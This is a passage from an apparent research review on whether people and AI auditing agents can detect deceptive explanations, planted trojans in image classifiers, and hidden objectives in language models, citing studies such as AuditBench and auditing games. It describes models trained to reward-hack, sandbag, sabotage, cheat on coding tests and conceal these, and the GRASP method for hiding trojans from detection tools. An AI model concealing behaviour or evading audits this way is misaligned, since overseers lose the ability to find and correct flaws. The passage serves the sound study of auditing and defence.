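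Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were correct and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they had based it on, which was the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, so people who relied on the explanation could hardly tell the two apart.

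*Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) reports the experiment that comes closest to a detection test. Participants saw film reviews that a neural network had classified as positive or negative, with the words behind the classification highlighted. For the deceptive versions, the researchers reversed the classification and highlighted words that would support the reversed one. Each participant saw 25 examples, a random mix of honest and deceptive, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the classification was correct.

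The average was 3.74 for honest examples and 3.58 for deceptive ones. The difference was statistically significant, and Schneider and colleagues take it to mean that people can detect deception "collectively". But a gap of 0.16 points is almost useless to a single reviewer, and it is surprisingly small given that anyone who read the review could judge whether it was positive. The researchers removed 60 of their 200 participants for answering too fast or always giving the same answer, but many of the rest may still have skimmed. The study had no group without highlights, so we can't tell how much the highlights contributed.

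### What could have raised suspicion?

None of these studies asked people directly whether an explanation was misleading. They also differed in how much evidence participants had against it.

| Study | What the researchers measured | What could have exposed the deception |
|---|---|---|
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | Willingness to deploy the model | Nothing, except in the interactive version |
| Correll and colleagues | Agreement, trust, perceived fairness | The pattern of predictions across eight candidates |
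| Masters and colleagues | Changes of route | Travel times on the map |
| Li and Yin | Fairness of decisions, opinions of the explanation | Scores that made little sense for the case |
| Spillner and colleagues | Changes of answer, trust | Claims about music the AI had not heard |
| Danry and colleagues | Belief in the headline | General knowledge, faulty logic |
| Fan and colleagues | Trust in the answer | Knowledge of the subject |
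| Schneider and colleagues | Agreement with the verdict | The review itself |

In the bar exam study, 12 of 28 people mentioned race or gender, which is the closest figure to a hit rate. They noticed a problem with the model, though not necessarily with its explanation. There is no false-alarm rate to compare this with, because no group saw a fair model.

People overlooked cues that seem obvious in hindsight. Some of the Eurovision explanations praised the singer's delivery or the tempo, even though the AI had only the lyrics. None of the 23 people who commented on how plausible the explanations were mentioned this. One noticed that different explanations contradicted each other. Looking for contradictions is a promising check for auditors, who read many explanations of the same model, but most of the volunteers seem to have judged each explanation separately.

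People noticed a suspicious style more easily than misleading content. Flattery and formulas persuaded few people in the route study, while long-winded or selective comparisons worked well. Noticing style gives a reviewer little protection against a competent deceiver, who would avoid flattery. Concept labels are only a few words long, so reviewers have hardly any style to judge.

Knowledge of the subject helped in one study but not in another. When Fan and colleagues' participants relied on their own knowledge, their trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones, a much wider gap than among people who relied on the explanation. The gap was wider mainly because they trusted correct answers more, as their trust in wrong answers was almost the same as the other group's 4.53. Trust in wrong answers was about a point lower on easy questions than on hard ones, presumably because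 more people knew the right answer.

In the headline study, by contrast, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more likely to believe false headlines after reading a deceptive explanation. The studies measured different things, since people can feel well informed without knowing the fact they need to check an answer. An auditor of a neural network usually lacks both that confidence and that fact. She may know a lot about recruitment, for example, but she doesn't know beforehand what a particular feature in a recruitment model responds to.

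Schneider and colleagues explain why some lies can't be detected from the explanations alone. Suppose a system always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, and supports each answer with matching reasons. Someone who doesn't know what a cat is will find every explanation consistent. Similarly, a reviewer can't detect a false label that fits the rest of a report without looking at the inputs behind it. Software has the same limitation, but it can do much better than people when trained on labeled examples. The researchers' trained detectors exceeded 90% accuracy when the alterations were large enough, but rarely reached 60% when they were very small. Guessing would have scored 50%.

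### The missing experiment on falsified labels

The study closest to a test of false concept labels, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), used pictures instead of words. It gave 33 people the same kind of task as the railway study by Müller and Klausing. This time, the five snippets beside each photograph, which supposedly showed what the AI had seen, matched the photograph to different degrees. Müller chose the snippets by hand. The table gives the average ratings of the AI's performance, again out of 100.

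| What the five snippets showed | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The same action in the same position relative to the tracks | 62.8 |
| The same position, but one wrong action throughout | 56.6 |
| The same position, with varying actions | 54.8 |
| The same action, in varying positions | 39.9 |
| Only a surface match, such as similar clothing | 31.9 |

People clearly noticed when the snippets got the position wrong or had nothing to do with danger. They were much more tolerant of a wrong action, such as five people standing on the tracks when the person in the photograph was walking. Participants also described each set of snippets in their own words. When the action was wrong, only 35% of these descriptions mentioned an action, perhaps because people thought it was unimportant.

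These participants had two advantages over a reviewer who faces a deceptive label. They could compare the snippets directly with the photograph, and the errors made the AI look worse, whereas a dishonest developer would want to make it look better. If the AI had actually reacted to clothing, such a developer would show snippets of people on the tracks, which would match the photograph perfectly and presumably earn the highest rating. Müller did not set out to test deception, and participants who saw a mismatch had good reason to blame the AI rather than the explanation.

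No known study has tested whether people notice deliberately falsified concept labels. One could be based on the invented recruitment model that marks down women's colleges. Some reviewers would see the responsible feature labeled accurately, and others would see it labeled "private education". Other models would contain a feature that really does respond to private education, so reviewers who flagged every such label would raise false alarms. All reviewers would have to say which labels they believed were false, not just whether they trusted the model.

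Whether reviewers noticed the misleading label would probably depend on what else they could see. If they saw only the labels and importance scores, they would be in much the same position as the law students who saw no mention of race, and there is little reason to expect them to do better. If they could also read the job applications that activate the feature, the college names would give them a real chance of noticing. Even then, some might read "private education" first and interpret the college names to fit it, as one expert in the DECODE study seems to have done with labels that nobody had falsified.

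## Can people find a planted flaw in an image classifier?

An experiment on falsified labels needs a model with a hidden flaw that the experimenters know about. Researchers already build such models by planting trojans, also called backdoors. A model with a trojan has been trained to give a chosen wrong answer when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, and it behaves normally otherwise.

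The experiments in this section tested whether people could use honest explanations to find a known flaw. Most of the explanations were pictures rather than named concepts.

### Twelve trojans in one classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted four trojans of each of three kinds in a standard image classifier. The classifier sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large public collection. They planted the trojans by training it a little further on a slightly altered copy of the data.

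A patch trigger is a small picture pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley face that makes the model classify the photograph as "bullfrog". A style trigger changes the look of the whole photograph. For example, giving everything the texture of elephant skin makes the model classify it as "ice cream". The third kind of trigger is an ordinary object already in the photograph, such as a fork, which makes the model classify it as "cicada". To plant the fork trojan, the researchers took training images that already contained forks, about one in every 1,500, and changed only their labels, to "cicada".

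Half of the patches and styles worked on any photograph, and the others each worked on only one category. For example, a strawberry made the model label a red wolf as a goose but had no such effect on other animals. Planting the trojans lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

Test photographs can't reveal a trojan unless at least one of them contains the trigger. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Casper gave trojans as an example of dangerous behaviour that appears only on very unusual inputs. He argued that ordinary testing may be almost unable to find such behaviour, and that looking inside the model is one of the few alternatives.

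### What a reviewer saw of the fork

Casper and colleagues compared nine tools that generate pictures of whatever drives the model towards a given answer. For the fork trojan, each tool searched for pictures that made the model answer "cicada". One of the simplest starts with a patch of random pixels, pastes it into different photographs and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the "cicada" score. The resulting patch may produce that answer without looking like anything a person would recognise. Other tools therefore allow only patches that an image generator can produce, which tend to look more like real things.

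A tool called SNAFUE finds real photographs to show the reviewer. It compares the activations produced by generated patches with those produced by about 265,000 natural images, then tests the 300 closest matches on the model and keeps the best ten. It skips images that already look like the target category to the model, so that the reviewer doesn't just see ordinary examples of that category. This approach depends on having the trigger in the collection, and it may still miss the trigger. When the researchers added the four patch triggers to the collection, only two appeared among the ten images for their trojan.

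The participants were 1,000 online workers in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from one tool, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For the fork trojan, each participant looked at ten pictures and chose from eight words, including "fork". For patches and styles, the eight options were images, and Casper and colleagues asked which of them the pictures "remind you of". The wrong options resembled the trigger in colour or meaning. Participants did not have to understand how the model worked or decide whether it had a flaw.

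Guessing would give 12.5% correct answers. The best result was 49%, averaged over the twelve trojans. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. If people recognised a share p of the triggers and guessed at random on the rest, then

p + (1 − p) ÷ 8 = 0.49,

which gives p ≈ 0.42. None of the tools reliably revealed the style triggers. The group that saw all nine tools' pictures did best overall, but its lead could easily be chance.

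Tools that generated pictures for the ten internal units that most strongly raised the wrong answer's score helped people less than tools that worked from the answer itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that the model represents a trigger through a pattern across many units, and that many of the units that affect an answer have little to do with the trigger. A reviewer who reads labels on single units would face the same problem, even if every label were accurate.

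### Why heat maps missed a visible trigger

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 tools that produce heat maps. These tools had a much easier task, because the researchers gave them photographs that already contained a patch trigger. No people took part in this test. The researchers measured how well each heat map matched the true position of the patch, and compared the result with that of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the model.

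Only one tool, occlusion, consistently beat the edge detector, though five others did slightly better than the detector on average. Occlusion covers one area of the photograph at a time and records how the classifier's answer changes. When it covers the smiley face, the answer "bullfrog" disappears. Ten of the 16 tools rely on gradients, which measure the effect of tiny changes to individual pixels. They probably did poorly because a slightly altered smiley face is still a smiley face, so no single pixel seems to matter much.

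The measure was also strict. A map that highlighted only the eyes and mouth of the smiley face would score poorly, although a person might find it clear. The main problem would remain even with better heat maps, because the reviewer would still need a photograph with the trigger in it. Someone who saw the model label a photograph of a wallet with a green star on it as an orangutan would probably suspect the star without a heat map. Occlusion also works poorly for very small or very large features, such as a style trigger, which covers the whole picture.

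### The 2024 competition

The researchers turned their benchmark into a public competition, which Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. Entrants had to beat the 49% record on the same twelve trojans, again with 100 workers choosing from eight options. Jieun Yun's team won and set a new record with an improved image generator.

The runner-up was FEUD, a tool from Hayden Moore's team at Carnegie Mellon University. It reconstructs a rough trigger, has another model caption it, and uses the caption to redraw the trigger more realistically. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give its detailed results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US government research programme. The table compares these results with how often each trigger worked on the model.

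| Trigger | Kind | Wrong answer | Trigger worked | People recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley face | Patch | Bullfrog | 96% | 82% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Albatross | 93% | 92% |
| Green star | Patch | Orangutan | 98% | 45% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Goose | 92% | 17% |
| Jaguar | Style | Vizsla (a dog) | 98% | 13% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Ice cream | 100% | 5% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Ruler | 96% | 27% |
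| Wood grain | Style | Capuchin monkey | 82% | 5% |
| Fork | Object | Cicada | 31% | 85% |
| Apple | Object | Bucket | 39% | 3% |
| Sandwich | Object | Mobile phone | 37% | 88% |
| Doughnut | Object | Spoonbill | 43% | 76% |

The average was 45%, so only the winning entry can have beaten the old record. FEUD worked well for some objects and patches, but for styles the average was 12.5%, the same as guessing.

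The failures are more worrying than the average because they could lead a reviewer to approve a model with a trojan, even though nobody designed the explanations to mislead. Only 3% of people chose the apple, well below chance, so the pictures must have drawn them towards a wrong option. FEUD's caption described someone holding "a blue and green object". For the jaguar style, the caption described a dog standing in the grass. That is a sensible account of what should make a model answer "vizsla", so a reviewer who read it would probably conclude that the model was fine.

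Other tools did better on some of these triggers. Between them, the tools from 2023 and the competition helped people find every patch and object. Casper and colleagues take this as a reason to combine tools. The reason is sound, but a reviewer whose tools give conflicting results would still have to work out which to trust.

### How entrants found the secret trojans

The classifier also contained four trojans that the researchers had not disclosed in 2023. In a competition described on MIT CSAIL's web page *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants were invited to find them "by any means necessary", with one guess for each. Entrants knew that all four triggers were ordinary objects, and apparently knew which wrong answers they caused. Five teams took part.

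| Wrong answer | Secret trigger | Correct guesses | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | 5 of 5 | None |
| Drum | Carrot | 3 of 5 | Barrel, basket |
| Coho salmon | Chair | 4 of 5 | White dog |
| Punching bag | Potted plant | 3 of 5 | Boxing gloves, Christmas tree |

Two entries, the winning image generator and Angus Nicolson's TextCAVs, found all four. TextCAVs was the only entry that explained the model entirely in named concepts. It produces concept activation vectors without example pictures. CLIP, a separate model that represents text and images in a common format, turns a word such as "carrot" into a list of numbers. A simple conversion, learned beforehand, translates that list into a direction in the classifier's activations.

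Nicolson had a language model suggest words related to each ImageNet category and measured how sensitive the classifier was to each word. Most of the top-ranked words would be legitimate, since a classifier should be sensitive to drumsticks when it recognises drums. He therefore repeated the measurement on a classifier without trojans and looked for words to which only the trojaned classifier was sensitive. "Carrot" stood out for "drum" because a normal classifier should not associate the two.

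This is encouraging for concept-level explanations, but the method required a clean model for comparison. A reviewer may have one if the developer adapted a public model, but not if the developer trained the model from scratch. The method can also find only triggers that are on the list of words. In the main competition, where online workers saw the top five words for each trojan, TextCAVs came third, behind FEUD. An expert who can test new words and follow up on hunches may get much more from the same tool than someone who reads its output once.

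One wrong guess, "boxing gloves", may well reflect a real association in the model, since gloves and punching bags often appear in the same photographs, but it has nothing to do with the trojan. An accurate explanation can therefore satisfy a reviewer by showing a real association while the reviewer misses a dangerous one.

### Where automatic detectors stand

People may not need to find the trigger if software can tell them that a model has one. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, aimed to develop such software. Its organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, and research teams competed to identify the models that had them.

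The most successful approach, trigger inversion, works like the picture-making tools. It searches for a small change to the input that reliably produces one particular wrong answer, and flags the model if the search succeeds too easily. Its best score in each of the five rounds with image classifiers was between 0.86 and 0.93. A score of 0.9 means that the detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 90% of the time.

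These scores are good, but the conditions were favourable. Teams could develop their detectors on similar models with known trojans, and Reese and colleagues report that the detectors easily became too specialised. In most of the rounds the evaluators analysed, at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. Trojans are presumably far rarer in practice than in the competition, so many of the flags would be false alarms.

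The detectors also can't reliably show a person what the trigger is. They search for any change that produces the wrong answer, and such changes "often lack identifiable features", according to Reese and colleagues. In a test with traffic signs, most of the recovered patches that worked well looked like the planted trigger. But one produced the same wrong answer as a different kind of trigger, an image filter. Someone who saw that patch would know the model had a problem but would look for the wrong cause. The report lists explanations that human operators can understand as a goal for future research.

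### Are trojans a fair test?

Critics can object that trojans differ from the flaws a model picks up by itself, such as the spurious cues that volunteers looked for in earlier studies. Casper and colleagues partly agree, since training usually makes the link between a trigger and its wrong answer very strong, which may make trojans easier to find than natural flaws. In their report on the competition, they call the test "a basic sanity check". On this view, passing the test proves rather little about a tool's ability to find real flaws, but a tool that fails is unlikely to do better on them.

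FEUD's results suggest that whether people can find a trigger depends less on its strength than on whether it is an object someone can draw and name. Elephant skin worked every time, but almost nobody recognised it, while 85% of people recognised the fork, which worked in less than a third of cases. Strength can matter a great deal for automatic detectors. TrojAI's evaluators took four detectors that had been perfect on large language models with strong trojans and tried them on a dozen models with weaker ones. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. On smaller question-answering models, though, weaker trojans made little difference.

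Some natural flaws can't be drawn as an image, so a tool that draws triggers would not reveal them to a reviewer. The TrojAI evaluators trained a classifier on satellite images without planting a flaw, and found that its error rate for military facilities was markedly different for images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. They had tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, which exaggerates the effect, but it was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

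Yet the same tools can find some kinds of natural flaws. Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on an ordinary classifier and found that pasting a picture of a cat onto an envelope made the model answer "carton", and that the presence of young children made it label a tandem bicycle a tricycle. These flaws are real, but nobody knows how many others SNAFUE missed, which is why researchers plant trojans.

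The questions were a bigger departure from real reviewing. With eight options, people can pick the right answer because the pictures look slightly more like it than like the other seven, even if they would never have thought of it themselves. Casper and colleagues suspect that this happened with some pictures that were little more than noise. The researchers had also pointed each tool at the right category. A reviewer who didn't know where to look would need ten pictures for each of the 1,000 categories, or 10,000 pictures, of which only 160 would concern a trojan. Because every question was about a real trojan, the surveys measured a kind of hit rate but no false-alarm rate.

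The people who planted these trojans also did nothing to hide them from the tools, though a dishonest developer could. Many trigger-inversion tools succeed because a trojaned model's answers change little when someone slightly alters the trigger, so a search can close in on it gradually. One of the TrojAI teams developed GRASP, a way of training a trojan that removes this advantage. The trojan still worked, but those tools no longer found it. A reviewer would then see pictures with no trace of the trigger, even though nobody had tampered with the tool and it was run correctly.

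## Do internal labels help auditors find hidden behaviour in language models?

A language model can have hidden behaviours that an image cannot show, such as flattering only certain people or arguing against one kind of law. Concept labels should help auditors find these behaviours more than generated images do, because a label such as "criticism of regulation" gives an auditor a topic to ask the model about.

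Experiments on this question use models with planted behaviours and accurate labels. In most of them, the auditor is an AI system rather than a person. The experiments therefore test whether accurate labels help reveal a flaw in the model, and only indirectly whether a person would notice a misleading label.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a secret behaviour and a second team tries to find it. The search for four secret trojans in an image classifier worked in much the same way.

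Marks and colleagues (2025) ran an influential game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to have reward hacking as an objective and to conceal that objective. Reward hacking means earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what people want. Three of the four human teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

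That result is encouraging for auditing in general, but with only four teams, we can't tell how much any one tool contributed. Auditors who already know the hidden behaviour can't repeat the audit without the tool, and a difference between two teams may only reflect their skill.

AI agents can play the same game repeatedly, starting afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a 2025 rerun with an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internals. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. The success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. In one published example, the agent used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water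 too often, then confirmed this by testing.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning the game. This is good evidence that internal information can help, but it doesn't show how much the labels of a sparse autoencoder contributed. The training data may also be unusually informative in such a game, since the documents used to plant a behaviour can describe it outright. An outside reviewer may not have access to those documents. The 42% figure may also be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game.

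### Labels that looked suspicious afterwards

A game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners shows that people can interpret labels differently when they already know the answer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities by doing badly on tests. The auditors did not use sparse autoencoders, because training one for each model would have taken too long.

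After the game, the researchers applied ready-made sparse autoencoders to the two sandbagging models. Some of the most active features had labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal, and such features were more common than in the original model. Another feature, labeled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", was more active in one of the sandbagging models during tests than during ordinary chat. But its strength correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging, and it was not among the most active features, so an auditor would have had to pick it out from thousands of others.

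The original model also had a suspicious label. Its most active feature during the tests was labelled as explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, although the model had not refused anything. An auditor who saw this label could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model had a hidden behaviour. Taylor and colleagues say they remain "largely divided" on how useful sparse autoencoders would have been during the game. Their caution seems right, because they already knew which models had hidden behaviour when they read the labels, and the auditors would not have had the original model for comparison.

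### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on many models at once. They started with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a language model that anyone can download, and trained versions of it with 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

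The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour as a known fact about the model. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two levels of concealment.

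The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After a long investigation, it named ten behaviours that the model might have, and another language model judged whether any of them was correct. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, or 896 attempts per set.

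This scoring is lenient, because nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right. As in the trojan surveys, every model had a planted behaviour, so there is no false-alarm rate. An auditor may also find a real behaviour that nobody planted. In an early version of the benchmark, the researchers noticed that some models wrote the user's next message as well as their own. They traced this to an error in the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

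The label tool ran the model on 50 fixed prompts and listed up to 50 of the most active features for each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed features concerned only with grammar or formatting, then removed tokens whose features had no common theme. The agent couldn't get features for its own prompts, and it had no tool for looking up the texts behind a label. The company Goodfire had made the sparse autoencoder and its labels for the original Llama model, so nobody could have worded the labels to hide the planted behaviours.

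### What the tools added

With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The table compares this with some of the other conditions.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a given start to an answer, many generated prompts | 51.6% |
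| The same three methods, prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues the beginning of a text outside the usual chat format. The best tool had a second language model write up to 100 varied beginnings at a time. Among models trained on documents, it found 86.6% of the behaviours when concealment was weaker and 82.6% when it was stronger. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have found about 31% in models trained on conversations. A model that has read thousands of documents about its own behaviour may well reproduce parts of them, so the tool's impressive average depends a lot on how the researchers trained half of the models.

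Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five tools that read or change a model's activations. When concealment was weaker, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% on models trained on conversations. When concealment was stronger, they lowered success by an average of 3.5 percentage points on the document-trained models and 3.8 on the conversation-trained models. The two most effective tools were one method of changing activations and the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about activations.

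The models that were hardest to audit had both training on conversations and stronger concealment. For these models, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and the best tool beat chat alone by at most 2.1 percentage points. The poor result for labels is therefore partly due to the difficulty of these models. But labels also helped little on the easier models, where several other tools did well.

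### A label that helped and one that did not

Labels clearly helped the agent with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the labels. The list included features about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. It then found that the model was biased against regulation of AI but not against regulation in other fields.

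A rise from 1 to 8 is unlikely to be chance in a single comparison, but the researchers chose this case from many because the tool had made a difference. Other tools did better on the same model. Activation oracles led to the right answer in 14 runs, and two of the tools with generated prompts did so in 15. The researchers had trained this model on documents about its scepticism, which may have made the topic easier to see in its activations even when the prompt was about something else.

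The labels gave the agent a lead but no proof. The label "AI governance" could fit a model that was interested in AI regulation or one that was biased against it, and the agent learned which it was by talking to the model. A reviewer who had only the labels might have thought the model was just well informed.

In another case, the agent saw a relevant label but did not follow it up. When the model could not solve a programming problem, it wrote a program that simply returned the answers the tests expected, and presented this as a complete solution. One of the listed features had a label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was close to the hidden behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. It never gave the model an impossible problem with known tests, the obvious way to expose the cheating.

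None of the tools that use activations helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers. Ordinary prompts did not trigger the behaviour. The agent instead had the model write the user's side of a conversation, which produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

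### Why good evidence did not lead to the right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without having an agent investigate the model. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a description of the true behaviour and judged whether each piece of a tool's output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well in such tests but did little to help the agent find the behaviour, which the researchers call the "tool-to-agent gap". Part of the gap must come from the judge knowing the answer. A label about competitive programming looks like excellent evidence to a judge that has just read that the model cheats on programming tests.

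The researchers offer three explanations. One is that agents underuse good tools or use them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could choose how a model's answer began, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. This explanation should matter less for the labels, because the agent could get the whole list in one request.

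Noise is a more likely problem. Agents that read summaries of automated test conversations questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. The summaries raised success from 17 to 41 of 64 runs on a model that deferred to users even when they were wrong, but lowered it from 60 to 37 on a model that withheld information to protect animals. Lists of labels carry a similar risk because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, an agent has to decide which of many features are relevant without knowing what it is looking for.

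The third explanation is that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of it. The programming label is one example, but the same problem occurred with evidence in plain English, so better labels alone would not have solved it. One model's hidden behaviour was that it grew more enthusiastic during a conversation. The summaries described this, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and gave the wrong answer.

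### Planted behaviours may be easier to see

AuditBench may still overstate how useful labels would be in practice. Briefly training a model on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal activity, and an auditor may notice a concept that seems out of place. For example, researchers have trained models to keep a word secret. A simple way to find the word is to look for concepts that are active just before the model replies but appear nowhere in the conversation.

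*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the language model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the wrong range of possible results in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused it.

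The researchers collected many such cases and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Neither labels from a sparse autoencoder nor two other tools that turn activations into text made its predictions better than reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better ways to use the tools but found none. This makes it less likely that a weak agent alone explains the poor results in AuditBench.

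In these cases the prompt already contained the cause, so an active feature for it was unsurprising. A label might mention random numbers or minimum and maximum values, which anyone could see in the program. To predict correctly, the reader had to know whether those names caused the error. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs almost never included such a connection.

The task differs from an audit because the predictor knew which behaviour to explain, whereas an auditor has to discover it. An auditor who can run the model could also just try the changed prompt. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of their behaviours were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes. Models may represent behaviours like deliberate concealment more clearly. But if a tool can't help explain a coding mistake, there is little reason to trust it on harder questions.

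Other research also suggests caution about results from planted behaviours. *AuditBench* is one of several benchmarks built from narrowly trained models, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the readability of a planted behaviour depends strongly on the training method. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), measures intended to capture the realism of such models correlated with how well audits of them worked. The paper does not show that realism caused the difference, but a tool's success on one set of test models is a poor guide to its success on test models in general.

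### What carries over to human reviewers

A list of labels is the same whoever reads it, so if the 50 prompts never bring out a behaviour and its topic leaves no trace in the activations, people will have no more to go on than an AI agent. Like the agent, they would also have to turn a topic into a hypothesis and then test it, and hindsight could mislead them.

The agents' success rates don't carry over to human auditors. Anthropic found that its agents shared some failings with human auditors but also struggled with things people would not, such as keeping track of a long investigation. It warns that this limits conclusions about which tools would help people. A programmer who saw the label about competitive programming might immediately think of cheating on tests, because it is a familiar trick. On the other hand, people read slowly. Fifty features per token on 50 prompts would make 2,500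 entries before filtering, even if each prompt were only one token long. The experts in the DECODE study could judge only about a hundred features in two hours.

One small auditing game suggests that a skilled person can draw conclusions that an AI agent misses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. The audit used conversation transcripts, not internal labels. An AI agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher who read some of the most suspicious transcripts sorted all five models correctly within two hours. The agent had almost always described the sabotage in its summaries of single transcripts, but it lost this information when it combined them.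 The researcher was experienced in such audits and the saboteurs had not learned to hide, so the result may not hold for less experienced reviewers or for models that hide their sabotage.

AuditBench's agent knew that its task was to identify a planted behaviour, so it had a reason to keep looking when the labels seemed harmless. A person reviewing a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and may stop looking if the labels seem harmless.

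This matters most if the labels are false. Suppose a dishonest developer had renamed the features about AI regulation "public administration". The agent would have lost the clue that raised its successes from 1 to 8, but tools that used no labels found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs. An auditor who uses labels only to decide what to ask can recover from a false one by asking about other things, whereas a reviewer who approves the model because of its labels does no further questioning that could expose the error.

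## Can plain-language readouts of a model's activations be believed?

A label such as "AI governance" gives an auditor only a topic. A sentence could also describe what the model is doing with that topic, for example thinking about how to avoid detection. Activation verbalizers produce such sentences, but without an underlying feature that the auditor can check.

The experiments test whether verbalizers' texts, called readouts, are accurate. Language models did most of the judging, and no experiment measured whether people notice a false readout. The results still indicate how often a reviewer would encounter a false readout and what she could check it against.

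### From numbers to words and back

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, adds two language models to the one under study. Both start as copies of that model, whose own parameters stay fixed. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model under study processes a text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token in one layer.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a readout z, usually four or five short paragraphs.
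3. The reconstructor receives only z and produces a new list of numbers, R(z), which should match h.

Training tries to make the rebuilding error small:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖².

The double bars and the square mean that we subtract matching numbers, square the differences and add them up. The reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the readouts. The verbalizer learns by trial and error. Training makes it more likely to write the kinds of readouts that led to small reconstruction errors.

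Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − loss ÷ (loss from always guessing the average activation).

If always guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the autoencoder's loss is 0.15, the share of variation recovered is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. So even the best missed about a fifth of the variation between activations, and the score does not show whether that fifth contained something a reviewer needed.

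Unmodified copies of the model wrote nonsense at first, so the researchers gave them initial training. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text and asked it what a language model must be "thinking about" where each piece broke off, then trained the verbalizer to produce these answers from the corresponding activations. This brought the share explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. Readouts therefore sound like thoughts partly because the verbalizer first learned from guesses about thoughts, which Claude Opus 4.5 made from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

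### A good score without a true sentence

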